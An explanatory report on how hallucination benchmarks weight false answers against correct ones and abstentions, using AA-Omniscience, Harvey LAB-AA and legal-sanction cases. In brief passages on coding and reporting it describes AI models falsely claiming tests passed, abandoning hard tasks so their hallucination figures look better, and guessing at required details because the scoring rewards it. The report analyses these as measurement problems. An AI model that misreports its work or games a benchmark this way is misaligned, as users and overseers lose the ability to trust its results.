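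The order can reverse again when checking is easy. If mistakes are so harmful that the user will check everything anyway, Fable 5.1 is worth 68 − 90h and Carbon 59 − 63h, where h is the effort of one check as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Fable is ahead as long as h is less than about a third. The harm from mistakes is therefore enough reason to choose the more cautious model only if checking is also laborious or unreliable. Checking is often unreliable, because many of the unsupported claims on HalluHard cited real papers.

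Abstention can also have a cost. The formula counts it as 0, as though the user had never asked, but a person who gets "I don't know" has spent time on the question and must look elsewhere. If that costs a quarter of what a right answer is worth, the point at which Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 moves from an L of 0.54 to about 0.93. If it costs half, the point moves to 1.3. (This treats partly correct answers as abstentions.)

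To find out how many abstentions are needless, an evaluator has to run the test again and tell the model to guess. About 9 percent of the extra answers GPT-5-mini gave under that instruction were right, so they would have been worth having only for a user with an L below about 0.1.

### What four scoring designs let a model trade away

| Design | Example | What a model can exchange for false answers |
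|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Intelligence Index | Gains in unrelated skills, such as coding |
| Net score | AA-Omniscience net score | Right answers, at a fixed rate |
| Pass condition | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Nothing on a task where the false statement is serious |
| Separate scores, no total | Accuracy and hallucination rate side by side | Whatever the reader decides |

A **weighted average** suits someone who wants one model for many kinds of work and can't predict which kinds. Its drawback is that a high score on any component can make up for a low score on any other. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, a model that went from never guessing to always guessing would lose 5 points, which it could regain by scoring 33 points higher on FrontierCode.

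The weights also need a justification, and the usual one ignores how much harm errors do. For example, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Artificial Analysis' indices for particular professions weight skills only by how often they come up, based on O*NET, a US database of occupations. A pharmacist may rarely need to look up an unusual drug interaction, but the harm from one wrong answer could outweigh the benefit of a year of slightly better emails. It would be better to weight each skill by its frequency multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, although someone would have to estimate that harm.

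A net score makes explicit how heavily wrong answers count against right ones. If the evaluator publishes the counts, readers who disagree with that weight can apply their own. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have beaten 33 of the 36 models at launch. This is the standard objection to net scores, but the ranking was right for a user with an L of 1 and no means of checking answers, because most models did more harm than good on those questions. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, GPT-5 and Haiku would both have beaten a model that always refused, and a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of 0.

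A more serious limitation is that a net score only works for questions with one short answer. A legal memo has no single right answer, and it isn't divided into separate questions that a model could decline to answer.

**Separate scores** avoid an arbitrary weight and let each user apply their own. But readers and marketing departments tend to focus on one score, as they often do with accuracy on SimpleQA. Separate scores work best when the evaluator prints them in the same row and doesn't rank models by any one of them.

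### Harvey LAB-AA and credit lost to one hallucination

A **pass condition** suits long documents. In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), experts write the grading criteria to resemble the scrutiny that partners and clients give to legal work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example task involving a fictional $458 million acquisition. The agent reviews eight important contracts and related files, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria.

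Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is the firm's own version, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. It scores each task in four steps:

1. The model reads the case documents in a sandbox without internet access and produces the files the task requires.
2. Three judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) mark each criterion as passed or failed. A task has between 44 and 90 criteria.
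3. A separate check compares the files with the case documents. One judge lists statements that appear false, and a second re-examines each and upholds or dismisses it. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point.
4. The task's score is the share of the three judges who passed every criterion. If the files contain even one material hallucination, the score is zero.

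The table gives six of the results listed on 3 December 2026, all at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

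Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but ranked tenth. If its 1.68 material hallucinations per task were spread randomly, only about 19 percent of its tasks would have none and be eligible for credit. GPT-6 Astra's criteria pass rate was 5.4 points lower, but its score was almost the same. The difference between 8.9 and 8.6 percent is one verdict out of 360, from three judges on 120 tasks.

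In a weighted average, Muse Spark's thoroughness would have offset much of its fabrication. Harvey's research supports the stricter rule. Artificial Analysis reports that when legal experts in that research compared two otherwise comprehensive answers, they named hallucination as a main reason for preferring one to the other.

However, the pass condition discourages models from inventing details only when the rubric doesn't require them. Suppose a criterion requires a date that the model can't find in the documents. If the model leaves the date out, it fails the criterion and the task scores zero. If it invents one, the task probably still scores zero, but the guess might be right. Guessing at anything the rubric requires can therefore gain credit and never lose it, just as under accuracy scoring.

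Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which allows one or two missed criteria but still gives zero for a material hallucination. Because this measure makes leaving out an uncertain date safer than inventing one, it is the better headline score for anyone who wants to reward honesty.

The check also covers only statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. It leaves out citations to statutes and case law, so a memo that cited a nonexistent Supreme Court case could pass. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* presents the 0.03 figure as evidence of progress, even though it warns that a lawyer can lose a client's trust over one invented citation.

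OpenAI also names Claude Opus 5.5 as the best model from another company, with 0.59 material hallucinations per task. By 3 December the leaderboard listed Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 0.36, possibly a later addition. The eight OpenAI entries in the top fifteen all had 0.09 or fewer, while the other seven had 0.36 or more. The difference may well be real, but Artificial Analysis used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for the hallucination check, and a model might overlook the kinds of mistake that models in its own family make. The firm found little favouritism among the three rubric judges, but that result doesn't cover the hallucination check. Repeating the check with another company's model would show whether the choice of checker explains the difference.

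Pass conditions also produce low scores, and those scores come from few tasks. When a model passes around 20 percent of 120 tasks, chance alone could move its score by up to about 7 points in either direction. Astra for Law leads GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 6 points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than the 7-point margin suggests because both models did the same tasks. OpenAI says Astra for Law earned full credit "nearly 40% more often", which is correct but makes the lead sound more certain than it is.

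No Gemini model is among the top fifteen, so these results don't show whether Carbon's caution on short questions carries over to legal documents.

### Brainstorming

Someone who asks for twenty product names or ten possible causes of a fault expects to discard most of them, so L is close to zero, while a refusal is a real loss. A capability index or a writing test is the right guide for these tasks, and the hallucination rate can have almost no weight.

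The exception is a fact that ends up in the final product. If one of the ten suggestions is "a 2019 trial found the same effect", the user has to check that trial before repeating the claim. Checking one suggestion in ten takes little time, so this exception seldom changes which model to choose.

### Code that tests will check

When good tests exist, a failed run requires little more than another run. If a model succeeds on a share p of its runs and the tests reject every failure, it needs 1/p runs on average to produce a working solution. That is about 1.7 runs at 60 percent and 2.5 at 40 percent. An evaluator can divide the price of a run by p and compare models on cost per working solution, without adding a weight for hallucination.

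Tests catch errors only in the code they cover, and some code has no tests. For coding, a false report that the tests passed is the more relevant kind of hallucination, because it hides errors the tests would have caught. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure such false reports. OpenAI's evaluations of whether a model misreports its own coding work come closer, but a buyer would want an independent version.

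Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent benchmark covers data analysis, where a user may have no tests. Models answer each of 80 questions five times and get credit for a question only if all five answers are correct, because Artificial Analysis considers an analyst's answers useful only if they hold up without re-checking. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of being right on each attempt would score about 59 percent. The benchmark favours consistent models but gives no credit for admitting doubt.

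### Legal or medical research without review

L can be large in legal work. In June 2026 an Ontario tribunal ordered the lawyer Shahryar Mazaheri to pay $31,150 after he used Grok to draft filings that contained fake citations, according to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*. The adjudicators wrote that language models are "strongly predisposed to giving an answer — any answer — rather than admitting ignorance." In April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to explain a bankruptcy motion with 42 AI-generated fabrications. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists nearly 2,000 such cases worldwide.

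Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, so the number of cases can't be converted into a rate. Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that new cases fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Either better models or more careful lawyers could explain the drop.

If a correct answer saves a lawyer $50 of work and a false one leads to a $31,150 order with probability q, then L is 31,150q / 50, or 623q. Carbon's value on AA-Omniscience turns negative at an L of about 13, which corresponds to a q of about 2 percent. The $50 saving is invented and AA-Omniscience is harder than everyday research, so the true threshold will differ. The calculation also leaves out harm to the client, and in medicine the harm to a patient could be far greater.

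In general, if a share e of a model's answers is wrong, using the model without review is worthwhile only if L is below (1 − e) / e. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* found that legal research tools hallucinated in at least one of six queries, even though they retrieved documents first. At that rate, L must be below 5. For an L of 100, no more than about one answer in a hundred can be wrong. Those tools date from 2024, but Claude Opus 4.5 with search still had a hallucination rate of 33 percent on HalluHard's legal questions. Some of those failures were true statements with a faulty citation.

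For legal and medical use, evaluators shouldn't let strong reasoning make up for false statements at all. They should first require each model to pass a factuality check that includes case law for legal use and clinical guidelines for medical use, then compare the passing models on reasoning. MLCR-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis runs on long medical records, already passes an answer only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record.

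Even the best legal results don't justify skipping review. Astra for Law rarely misrepresented the case documents, but it didn't earn full credit on 79 percent of the tasks. OpenAI reports that 53.8 percent of Astra for Law's answers passed every check on a separate legal research test from the evaluation company Vals AI.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

The counts of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions are more useful than any single rate, because readers can also use them to calculate a model's value for any L. An evaluator who publishes only a rate should at least state its denominator.

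A few words in the prompt can change how often a model abstains. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts in full, and the one for LAB-AA lets a model abandon an impossible task but adds "Do not use it to escape difficulty." That instruction is sensible for paid work, but it discourages a model from saying that it can't do the task. The report should also say whether the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

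Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both run Harvey's benchmark, but with different setups. Vals AI uses Harvey's own software, six tools, and ready-made skills for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis leaves out those skills and requires exact file names. Vals AI warns that the two sets of results aren't comparable, so a score on the benchmark means little unless the reader knows who ran it and which version they used.

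Evaluators should report each effort setting separately, because hallucination rates can change with effort. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1 percent on LAB-AA at medium effort and 15.0 percent at maximum, but its material hallucinations per task rose from 0.03 to 0.06. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 0.56 material hallucinations per task at medium effort and 0.75 at maximum, while its cost per task rose from about $10 to $40.

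Hallucination rates can leave out abstentions. Artificial Analysis, for example, scores abandoned tasks as zero on every rubric measure but excludes them from hallucinations per task. If a model abandoned its hardest tasks, its hallucination figure would improve, so that figure is best read alongside the number of abandoned tasks.

An evaluator can describe a test's difficulty by publishing the rule for choosing its questions. For the hard subset of CritPt v2, a physics test, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Jackson and colleagues used a difficulty filter for AA-Omniscience but don't give its cut-off.

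Repeated runs show how much a score varies when a model answers the same questions again, but not how much it would vary with different questions of the same kind. On a 3,000-question test, the choice of questions alone gives Carbon's net score a margin of error of about 2 points either way and Fable 5.1's a margin of about 3. Carbon's 54-to-48 lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore fairly secure, but Opus's two-point lead over Fable is not.

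Results by domain help a specialist most, since a model's overall rank can hide its strengths. In November 2025, Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall on AA-Omniscience but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. But margins of error grow quickly as the questions are divided up. An average topic in version 1.1 has about 71 questions, which would give a model like Fable 5.1 a margin of nearly 20 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against using their 600 public questions for comparisons by domain. LAB-AA has five tasks in each area of law, so one task can move a model's score in that area by 20 points.
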